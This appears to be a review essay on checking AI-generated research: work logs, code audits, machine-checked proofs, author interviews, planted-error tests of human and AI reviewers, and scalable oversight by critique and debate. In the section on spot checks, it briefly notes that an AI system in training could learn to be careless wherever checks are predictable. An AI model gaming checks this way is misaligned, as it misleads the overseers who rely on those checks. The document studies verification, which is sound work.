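A later version of the study has somewhat different totals. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, quote it as giving 53.7% accuracy from the paper alone and 81.5% with the work records. In both versions, accuracy from the paper alone is barely better than guessing, and the records raise it by 23 percentage points in the earlier version and 28 in the later one.

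The checker is also well out of date. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reports that in eighteen months the best AI checkers went from finding about 30% of planted errors in policy research to finding 99%. A current model would probably make much better use of the logs, but no model can recover the number of discarded runs from a paper that doesn't mention them.

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the full logs and code for AI-generated research. This seems clearly right, and it is easier to do for an AI system's work than for a person's, because software can record every step automatically. However, the log has to include every attempt. If an author tried 19 variants before turning on the recording, the log would show only one successful run.

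Somebody also has to read the logs. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes an extreme case, METR's investigation of a hack by a large group of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR spent roughly $400,000 using AI to analyse them, and then had to worry about whether the AI had described them accurately.

### Published papers and their code

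People's papers often don't match their code either. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an AI system called AuditOwl to compare 100 random experimental papers from the conference's main track with their code. After a second pass that tried to refute every finding, 609 discrepancies remained in the 87 papers with retrievable code, with a median of seven per paper. Of the 609, 388 were of medium or high severity.

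Eleven machine learning researchers judged 120 of these findings, from 30 papers. They considered 2 wrong and another 10 trivial. That accuracy makes the audit practical, because a reviewer who can trust most findings doesn't need to spend days exploring an unfamiliar program. Each finding points to specific places in the paper and the code, and about half come with a small test that the agent wrote to check the claim.

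Most of the discrepancies, though, involved incomplete code or a description that didn't match what the code did, which isn't necessarily a deep error. Only 8% of papers had code that AuditOwl could find for every result it traced. Missing code stops a reviewer from checking a result, but the result may still be right. AuditOwl also found bugs and serious methodological flaws in papers that had already passed peer review.

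The researchers judged only what AuditOwl had found, so their verdicts can't show how much it missed. A different test suggests that such systems can miss a lot. *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* reports that the best result on SciCoQA, a collection that includes 92 real discrepancies between papers and code, was to find 46.7% of them. An audit like this gives good evidence of a problem when it finds one, but much weaker evidence that there are no problems when it finds nothing.

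A more direct check is to run the code again. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes agents that did this for a conference, covering 74 figures and 59 tables. Human reviewers compared the new plots with the published ones and judged them a good match whenever the code ran successfully within the computing budget. The agents' commands took only 6.34 hours in total. Ten papers with unresolved issues went through a second round, after which their authors could explain or revise whatever was still unclear.

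A match shows that the code produces the published numbers, but not that the numbers support the conclusion. Suppose the code behind the best-of-20 report tries all 20 variants and prints the highest score. It will print exactly 1.9 again with the same random numbers, and still about 1.9 on average with new ones, because it picks the best of 20 each time. The gain only disappears if somebody reruns the winning variant by itself.

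### What a spot check buys

Few reviewers have time to check everything, so they have to choose what to check. Suppose a report contains 30 claims, 3 of which are broken, and a reviewer thoroughly checks 10 at random. The first broken claim has a 20 in 30 chance of going unchecked. If it does, the second has a 19 in 29 chance, and if both do, the third has an 18 in 28 chance. Multiplying these gives a 28% chance that all three go unchecked, so the reviewer has a 72% chance of finding at least one.

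A 72% chance of finding a broken claim is a good result for a third of the work, if one is enough to send the report back. Reaching 95% would take 19 checks. If only one claim is broken, ten checks will include it just a third of the time. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises a broken claim when checking it. A reviewer who recognises only half of them would find at least one 43% of the time, instead of 72%.

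Choosing the right claims to check helps more than checking more claims. Suppose the conclusion depends on 8 of the 30 claims, and one of those 8 is false. A reviewer who checks 10 claims at random has only a one in three chance of including it. Checking all 8 is certain to include it and takes two fewer checks. To find the 8, the reviewer can ask of each claim whether the conclusion would still hold if that claim were false. This is usually much quicker than checking the claim.

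The reviewer should also ask what else must be true for the conclusion to hold, because the most important claim may not be stated. The best-of-20 report, for example, depends on the unstated claim that the gain is bigger than luck would produce in 20 tries.

If checks are predictable, an author or an AI system in training can learn to be careless about everything else. Using the two spare checks on randomly chosen claims would at least give every claim some chance of being checked.

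### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, a computer can check every step, so nobody needs to spot-check the reasoning. This helps because AI systems now write more mathematics than people can read. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on unsolved problems and withdrew three within a day because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

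The following month, Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP within four hours of each other. Leslie Valiant posed the problem in 1979. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers by formulas that differ only in some plus and minus signs. There is a fast way to calculate the determinant, but the theorem implies that calculating the permanent of a grid of ordinary numbers takes a number of additions and multiplications that grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

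Anthropic's proof is 70 pages long and comes with 73,000 lines for the proof checker Lean. OpenAI's comes with 440,000 lines. *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reported the day after the proofs' release that no mathematician had yet gone through them. That would be a good reason to wait if these were ordinary proofs of a famous problem. But Lean's kernel, a small core program, accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, however confidently the proof is written.

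Lean doesn't check whether the theorem in the file is the one people care about. For example, someone could formally prove that the bill-splitting function never gives two people shares more than a cent apart. This is true, since the function gives everyone the same share. But the theorem leaves out the rule about the total, so the restaurant can still end up a cent short.

For VP ≠ VNP, a reader has to check the definitions. VP is meant to contain everything that can be calculated efficiently with additions and multiplications. If the formal definition accidentally left out some of those calculations, the theorem would be easier to prove and much less interesting. Checking this takes expertise, but the statement and its definitions are usually a tiny part of the file. Two separate proofs also help, because the same slip would probably have to occur in both.

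Authors can make this check easier. *Hilbert functions over the exterior algebra and f-vectors in higher rank III* (2026) is a good model. A mark beside each result shows whether Lean has checked all, part or none of it, or whether the formal proof relies on an unproved assumption. A separate file pairs each printed result with its formal version and notes where the definitions take a different form.

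Assumptions like these are easy to miss when a proof is described as "formally verified". The formal proof in *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026) takes two published results as given. It also runs its largest calculations outside Lean's kernel, so a reader has to trust more of Lean's software than usual. The paper discloses both, and neither is a reason to doubt the result, but a reader should know what the computer has checked.

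Most research conclusions aren't theorems, so this method won't help with them. A Lean proof can show that the best of 20 useless variants gains about 1.9 points on average, but it can't show how many variants a researcher tried.

### Papers with placeholder results

Reviewers can find some faults without logs or formal proofs. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 submissions to the ICLR 2027 conference and at least 13 preprints that contained placeholder results or unfinished entries. Several had captions with instructions to the author to replace the numbers with real measurements before submission.

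According to the abstract of one preprint, a new method succeeded on 100% of the problems in one test and did better than its rivals. The table behind this claim is captioned "Planning scenario, not measured results". The caption is honest, but someone who read only the abstract would have no reason to suspect the claim.

Shah searched for such phrases automatically, then checked the matches by hand, and he thinks there are more. He adds that the wording doesn't prove that AI wrote the papers or that anybody meant to mislead. Some cases are mild, such as a few table entries marked "TBD". In the worst cases, though, it is hard to believe that the researchers read their own papers before submitting them.

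### Asking the authors

Nihar Shah, who also co-wrote the study of logs and code, is an editor-in-chief of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR). In August 2026 he tested directly whether authors knew what was in their papers. He informally picked ten submissions that the journal was about to reject without review and invited their authors to talk about them. One paper's author withdrew it, another was too busy, and a third agreed to meet but didn't turn up. Shah met the other seven papers' authors.

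He asked basic questions, such as what a symbol meant or where the paper supported a claim in its abstract, and technical ones about particular formulas, theoretical results and the design of experiments. The Chinese outlet 机器之心, in *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), reports the results:

| What the authors could answer | Papers |
|---|---|
| All the basic and technical questions | 1 |
| The general ideas, but not the technical details | 3 |
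| Not even the basic questions | 3 |

Each of the last three papers had a single author, so nobody could blame a colleague. Two of those authors seemed to understand almost nothing in their papers. The third couldn't find where the paper supported several of the main results in its abstract. Two authors who had failed the basic questions later emailed answers, and a detection tool classified both emails as entirely AI-written, which is a good reason to hold the interview live.

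An interview can also reveal what a paper omits. One author, while explaining an analysis, unwittingly described changing it repeatedly until the result became statistically significant. A reviewer would normally need the logs to find that out.

Only one author answered everything, and Shah still found a major error in one of that paper's main conclusions. The author agreed. TMLR rejected the paper but allowed a corrected version, an option it did not give the other nine papers it rejected.

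The result of three out of seven can't be generalized to all submissions, because the journal had already judged these papers weak. The method is also too slow to use widely. Shah spent 20 to 25 hours on eight papers, and he used a language model to help him understand them. TMLR now rejects about 53% of submissions without review, up from about 6% in 2023, so interviewing only their authors would still be a huge job.

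### Automated interviews from January 2027

TMLR plans to automate the interviews with a system called greCAPTCHA, which writes questions about a paper and grades the author's answers. The journal's editors announced in *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026) that from January 2027 some authors will have to take an interview before their paper can go to full review.

In *greCAPTCHA* (2026), Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, including Shah, tested a prototype on 31 researchers, mostly PhD students. Each participant answered eight questions about a paper of their own and eight about an unfamiliar paper they had received the day before, with 15 minutes for each paper. Two multiple-choice questions asked for facts from the paper. The others asked participants to justify a choice the paper didn't explain, define a concept it took for granted, or describe conditions under which its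 method would fail.

Participants averaged 49.7 out of 100 on their own papers and 27.2 on the unfamiliar ones. A randomly chosen own-paper test would have a higher score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar-paper test about 90% of the time. This rose to about 93% without the multiple-choice questions, which people could answer by searching the text. One participant, who had asked an AI model to explain the whole unfamiliar paper beforehand, scored 1.3 on it and 51 on their own.

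That is a promising result for 15 minutes of questions, but it isn't accurate enough to reject papers automatically. Payan and colleagues put the best achievable false alarm rate at around 20%, so the test would fail about one genuine author in five. Three people scored lower on their own paper than on the unfamiliar one. Others lost marks on parts a co-author had done, or because the grader expected one particular answer. When the grader rejected one participant's explanation of their own invention, the participant protested, "I made this up myself". Payan and colleagues say that a failed answer should not by itself count as proof of a violation.

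The system may also work less well in use than it did in the experiment. Participants didn't know the purpose of the test and had little reason to study somebody else's paper, whereas a person who wanted a publication could spend a week learning an AI-written paper. One participant scored 50.6 on an unfamiliar paper in their own area after five minutes of preparation, close to the 53.1 they scored on their own paper. On average, people did not do significantly better on unfamiliar papers from their own field, but with only about 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

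If a dishonest author does spend that week studying, the interview has arguably done some good, because someone now understands the paper and might notice its faults. Payan and colleagues aim to measure the "capacity to verify", meaning the knowledge somebody would need to check the work. They state that having this capacity doesn't show that the author checked the work or that the work is correct, and that a knowledgeable author can still invent data.

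A paper can also be correct even if it has no author who could take the interview. Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP lists Claude as its only author, and the reason to believe the proof is that Lean checked every step.

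## How many errors reviewers find, with and without AI help

Few papers come with a proof that Lean can check, so journals still depend on reviewers to find the faults. Researchers can't easily measure what share of the faults reviewers find, because nobody knows how many an ordinary paper contains. They therefore plant errors in a decent paper, give it to reviewers and count how many of the planted errors each one reports.

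The result depends on which errors the researchers plant. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of local slips, such as a wrong number in a sentence, and 20% of deep errors. On a test with equal numbers of each, the reviewer finds 55% of them. But if four out of five errors in real papers are deep, perhaps because authors have already fixed most of the slips, the same reviewer finds only 34%. Planted errors can also be easier to spot than real ones, for example when a changed number contradicts a table that the researcher forgot to change.

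Counting the errors a reviewer catches also ignores false alarms. A reviewer who objected to every sentence would catch every error in a sentence but would be useless. To measure false alarms, someone has to check all the reviewer's other complaints, and some of those will be about real faults in the original paper.

### What human reviewers find

The best-known tests of human reviewers come from the medical journal BMJ. Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper the journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 replied. On average, they commented on two weaknesses. Only 10% found four or more, and 16% found none. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether hiding the authors' names or requiring signed reports would help reviewers find more weaknesses, but neither made any difference.

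In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, Schroter and colleagues (2008) gave 607 BMJ reviewers three papers, each with nine major planted errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper. Some then attended a workshop or used a self-teaching package, while others got no training. The averages for the next two papers were 2.71 and 3.0, and the training had only small effects.

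These figures may understate what reviewers noticed, because someone who has found one fatal flaw may see little point in listing the other eight errors. The error reviewers reported most often was a flaw of this kind, a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned it, compared with less than 40% of the others.

Journals usually ask more than one person to review a paper. If three reviewers each had an independent 29% chance of finding any given error, at least one would find it 64% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, since some errors are obvious to most reviewers and others to almost nobody. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw.

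### A hundred errors in ten psychology papers

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) gave AI systems a similar test. Litvak planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers, covering statistics, measurement, cause and effect, and how widely a result applies. The first set was too easy for the models, so he made the errors harder to find, partly by deleting text, such as a sentence explaining how a paper's main measure was calculated.

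The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. Price didn't predict performance well. GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents per paper, while Refine.ink, another commercial tool, cost about $50 per paper and caught 57 errors.

The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one case, Litvak had removed the details of a paper's preregistration (a plan researchers file before collecting data) and the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without that statement, a careful reviewer would ask whether they had tried many measures and reported only the one that worked, as in the best-of-20 report.

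Pooling the systems' results clearly helps, but the systems miss some of the same errors. The eleven systems in Litvak's ranking all missed the same seven errors. If their misses had been independent, there would have been less than a 2% chance of all eleven missing even one error.

Pooling also produces a lot to read. Those eleven systems made 3,641 comments, or about 364 per paper, though many must have been duplicates. In its best run, GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, about 71 of them on planted errors. Litvak did not check whether the rest were right. He also used an AI model to match comments to errors and checked only some of the matches by hand.

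He did not give the papers to human reviewers, so the 71 isn't directly comparable with the BMJ results, but the gap is large. Newer models seem to do better. Гоменюк (2026) reports in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* that language models beat people at finding methodological errors in clinical studies. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 99%, the same as the best AI checkers on policy research. At least in some fields, planted errors may soon be so easy to find that they no longer distinguish the best models.

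Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, accepts that AI is good at spotting errors, but argues that a test using errors planted in clinical trials has little in common with ordinary review in the life sciences. Litvak has a similar worry about his own test, because nobody knows how common each kind of error is in real papers. One could estimate this from the share of planted errors a system catches, but only for the kinds it sometimes catches. If it catches 10% of one kind, each one it finds in a real paper suggests about ten in total. If it never catches omissions, the errors that matter most here, their number can't be estimated this way.

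### Local slips and broken claims

Two larger tests used machine learning papers with quite different planted errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 15 recent machine learning papers and 15 from astrophysics. They chose errors with a definite location, such as a flipped sign in an equation, two swapped digits or a misquoted source. A "general" category ranged from typos to an abstract that contradicted the rest of the paper.

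The table shows the share of errors that some of the AI reviewers caught in the astrophysics papers. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, combines models from three companies, runs code to check numbers and looks up the cited papers.

| AI reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence prompt | 9.3% | 55.8% | 32.5% | 48.8% | 36.7% |
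| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 18.2% | 79.5% | 75.6% | 72.7% | 61.3% |
| Claude Code, detailed prompt | 26.7% | 91.1% | 71.4% | 55.6% | 61.0% |
| Skepthical | 46.7% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 82.2% | 70.6% |

On the machine learning papers, GPT-5.5 with the detailed prompt caught 81.1% of the errors and Skepthical caught 76.7%, a difference within the margin of error. The strongest systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtle errors.

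The choice of model mattered most. With the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 11.9%. Better instructions also helped some systems a lot. Claude Code caught 28.8% of the astrophysics errors when the prompt just asked for a referee report, and 61.0% with detailed instructions and the same tools. It read the paper and replied when given the simpler prompt, but the detailed instructions led it to write and run 21 scripts to check numbers and equations. It never looked up a cited paper, although it could have, which probably explains why Skepthical, which has to look up citations, did better on them.

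In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) planted errors closer to deep ones. A model listed a paper's main claims, then edited the text so that one of them no longer held. It could change several passages so that the error wouldn't show up as a simple contradiction. The benchmark has 713 such papers, all originally accepted by a leading machine learning conference. Human annotators checked 118 of the errors and judged 110 valid.

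Each AI reviewer could name up to ten suspect passages, ranked by importance. GPT-5 did best, but its list included the planted error 39.1% of the time, and its first choice was right 9.0% of the time. It typically named eight or nine passages per paper, so a person checking them all would read about 22 passages for each planted error found.

The 39.1% and 81.1% detection rates aren't a fair basis for concluding that AI reviewers catch slips twice as often as broken claims. GPT-5 is an older model than GPT-5.5, and Xi and colleagues deliberately excluded easy errors. They told the model that planted each error to look for it in the edited paper, and discarded the error if the model found it. This removed about half of the errors that had survived the earlier filters.

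The test was lenient in one respect, because a reviewer got credit for pointing to any one of the passages involved, even when the error lay in how several fit together. The planted errors also had to be detectable from the text, which excludes cases like the best-of-20 report. A fairer comparison would test the same model on the same papers, with some errors confined to one passage and others spread across several, and ask it to explain each error rather than just point to it.

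### How often the complaints are wrong

Zubeldia and colleagues also gave the AI reviewers clean copies of the papers, then used other AI models and some automatic checks to judge the resulting complaints. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the complaints were clearly false (the paper calls this share the false positive rate). Complaints about mathematics were much less reliable. Those from the strongest systems were false 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

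A reviewer that makes few false complaints can still reach a poor overall verdict. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) asked four AI models to review 200 articles already published in journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The models recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of the 800 reviews. When Hamroun planted one serious flaw in each paper, the models caught between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws.

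These harsh verdicts weren't necessarily wrong, because published papers can have faults and journals often ask for major revisions before accepting a paper. But one model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the papers, while another did so for all of them. Giving every paper the same verdict doesn't help an editor choose between them, however good the comments are. AI reviewers' scores can also depend on how a paper is presented, not just on whether it is sound.

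### The dispute over AI peer reviews

Catching errors is only part of a reviewer's job, and researchers disagree about whether AI now writes better reviews overall than humans do. King and Worthington (2026) make the boldest claim, in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. They used 134 human reviews of 124 papers, from a Harvard service that pays experts well to comment on papers before authors submit them to a journal. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers, and GPT-5.5 judged whether the human or AI review was better. A review won only if GPT-5.5 picked it both when it was shown first and when it was shown second.

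King and Worthington report that the AI review ranked higher than the human one in 87 to 100% of pairs, both overall and in areas such as methods and writing. It also made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that three former journal editors each compared ten pairs without knowing which reviews were AI-written, and also mostly preferred the AI reviews.

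An AI model judged most of the pairs, and it may have favoured the AI reviews. Li cites research arguing that AI models think alike, and points out that the editors hadn't read the papers as closely as a reviewer or author would. The main comparison also used only the two reviews, without the paper, which is when polish is most likely to sway a judge. King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test whether the judge favoured it, and in a separate check they gave the judge the whole paper. The AI review still won at least 132 of 134 pairs.

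That last result makes it unlikely that polish explains everything. But if a human expert found a flaw too subtle for GPT-5.5, the AI judge, to recognise, it might have treated the objection as a mistake. King and Worthington also did not plant errors, so their study can't measure how many faults either kind of reviewer missed.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 specialist scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer gave enough evidence. They also picked the best and worst human review of each paper.

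| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often important. This conflicts with King and Worthington's finding that the AI made far fewer incorrect claims than paid experts. Their newer model may explain some of the difference. Specialists may also have noticed mistakes that an AI judge would miss.

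The researchers limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper, while people could write as many as they liked, including minor ones. This difference favors the AI reviewers when the results are compared as percentages. In total, the best human reviewers raised about twice as many criticisms that met all three standards as GPT-5.2 did. Because of the limit, it is unknown how good GPT-5.2's next five criticisms would have been.

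Other comparisons are just as mixed. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 *BMJ Open* articles in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They also cite a study of 40 cardiology papers in which two editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. AAAI-26, an AI conference, added an AI review to each of about 23,000 papers. Authors and committee members later rated those reviews above human ones at identifying technical errors, according to *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026). But Li notes that authors mainly complained about weak big-picture judgement, nitpicking and wordiness.

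Length may explain part of the AI's advantage, because a longer review has more chances to match a concern raised in another review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that an AI review covered more of the concerns that human reviewers had raised than another human review did, but this lead largely disappeared after adjusting for length.

The case for adding an AI reviewer is much stronger than the case for replacing people. In the study of *Nature*-family papers, about 26% of the AI's criticisms were ones no human had made, and 48% of those were correct, significant and well supported. At an average of 4.2 criticisms per review, an AI reviewer would add one such criticism for about every two papers, which is useful for a few dollars or less. But three AI reviewers together raised only 46% of the criticisms that people had made, so replacing all three human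 reviewers with AI would lose more than half of them. Two AI reviewers also made the same criticism far more often than two people did.

### Written critiques

A human reviewer could also use AI to find faults and then decide which ones are real. This is a simple form of scalable oversight, the attempt to let people judge work they couldn't reliably judge unaided. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to critique short summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws, including some in summaries that other people had written to mislead.

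Saunders and colleagues compared how well a model could tell good answers from bad ones with how well it could explain what was wrong. Their results suggested that even large models had relevant knowledge that they left out of their critiques. A specific fault to check is much more useful to a reviewer than a vague warning.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to critique code. To create training data, the researchers paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe them as if they had found them during a review. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those by human contractors 63% of the time, and it caught more bugs than the contractors did.

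CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. The researchers could make it more thorough by adjusting how it generated critiques, but it then raised more false or trivial objections. People who used it to write their reviews caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer that didn't exist. They improved on its reviews by removing some of its mistakes, but found few bugs that it had missed.

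Critiques help most when a fault is hard to notice but easy to confirm once someone points it out. A reviewer can often check a reported bug by running the program. But when an AI critic says that an experiment doesn't support its conclusion, the reviewer needs much the same kind of difficult reasoning to judge the criticism as to judge the paper. A false objection can then persuade the reviewer to reject sound work.

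### Debate

Another method has two AI models argue for opposing answers while a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The hope is that the opposing model will find the weakness in a false argument and explain it. Khan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about long stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judges saw only the arguments and any quotations the debaters chose.

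Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. AI judges improved from 48% to 76%. Judges became more accurate when the debaters were selected to be more persuasive, which is encouraging because selecting for persuasiveness could easily have made them less accurate.

But the judges without help had neither a debate nor the story, so they were mostly guessing. Much of the improvement may have come from seeing relevant quotations. Peer reviewers usually have the whole paper but have difficulty working out whether its parts fit together. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks with AI judges. The judges did better with debate than without help when the debaters had a text the judges couldn't see. When the judges had the same information as the debaters, the results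 were mixed.

In a later study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge claims about COVID-19, a topic on which people already have opinions. Participants' judgements were 10% more accurate overall after an AI debate than after advice from a single AI adviser, which might argue for the wrong side. People who were sceptical of mainstream views also improved, but by less.

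Debate also needs a question with a suitable pair of answers. Two models could debate whether the best-of-20 method works, and a good opponent would say that a 1.9-point gain could easily be luck if there had been many attempts. But if neither model has the work records, they can't establish how many attempts there were. A judge may also find it easier to choose between two confident arguments than to notice that both rest on the same false assumption.

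### AI help in ordinary peer review

Conferences have begun to test AI help for reviewers, but these trials mostly assess the reviews rather than count the errors caught. At ICLR 2025, an AI system commented on reviewers' drafts. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite a study of this trial, covering more than 20,000 reviews, in which 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews. The revised reviews were longer, and evaluators who didn't know which reviews had been revised found them more informative.

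Kim, Deng and colleagues ran a trial at ICML 2026, another large machine learning conference. They randomly assigned some papers and reviewers either to a policy that banned language models or to one that let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to judge the work. The policy made almost no difference to decisions, with 27.0% of papers accepted under one and 26.5% under the other, and average scores were nearly identical. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5 to 7% longer, and the people overseeing the process rated them slightly better.

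This result leaves open whether AI helps reviewers find errors. Even the permissive policy prohibited asking a model for a paper's weaknesses, the kind of help the critique experiments tested. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one forbidden use. The two groups therefore differed less than intended. Even if reviewers had followed the rules, similar acceptance rates wouldn't show whether either group had accepted fewer unsound papers.

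### TMLR's reviews of soundness

In July 2026 TMLR announced an experiment in which every submission gets one AI review, limited to whether the work is sound, alongside the usual human reviews. The journal needs help keeping up with submissions. Jessica (2026), in *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, reports that it used to receive 500 in about 60 days and now receives that many in 19.

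Limiting AI reviewers to soundness seems sensible, because they are best at finding technical faults, and authors complain most about these reviewers' judgement of the bigger picture. The limit also makes their comments easier to check, since a specialist can usually tell whether a missing control or a faulty equation is a real problem, but not whether an idea is exciting enough to publish.

Human reviewers will still have to deal with false alarms. If TMLR's AI reviews were like those of the *Nature*-family papers, with about four criticisms each and 14 to 18% of them wrong or unclear, reviewers would see roughly two bad criticisms for every three submissions. That isn't many to check, provided reviewers are willing to disagree with the AI. It may be harder to avoid the opposite mistake, where a reviewer might check a paper less carefully because the AI review found no serious problems.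 The AI could have missed an omission or, like the AI reviewers in Greenblatt's projects, accepted the claims in a persuasive write-up.

TMLR could measure this by planting errors in a few papers, with their authors' permission, and showing the AI review to only half of the human reviewers. It could then count how many errors each group caught, including those the AI had missed.
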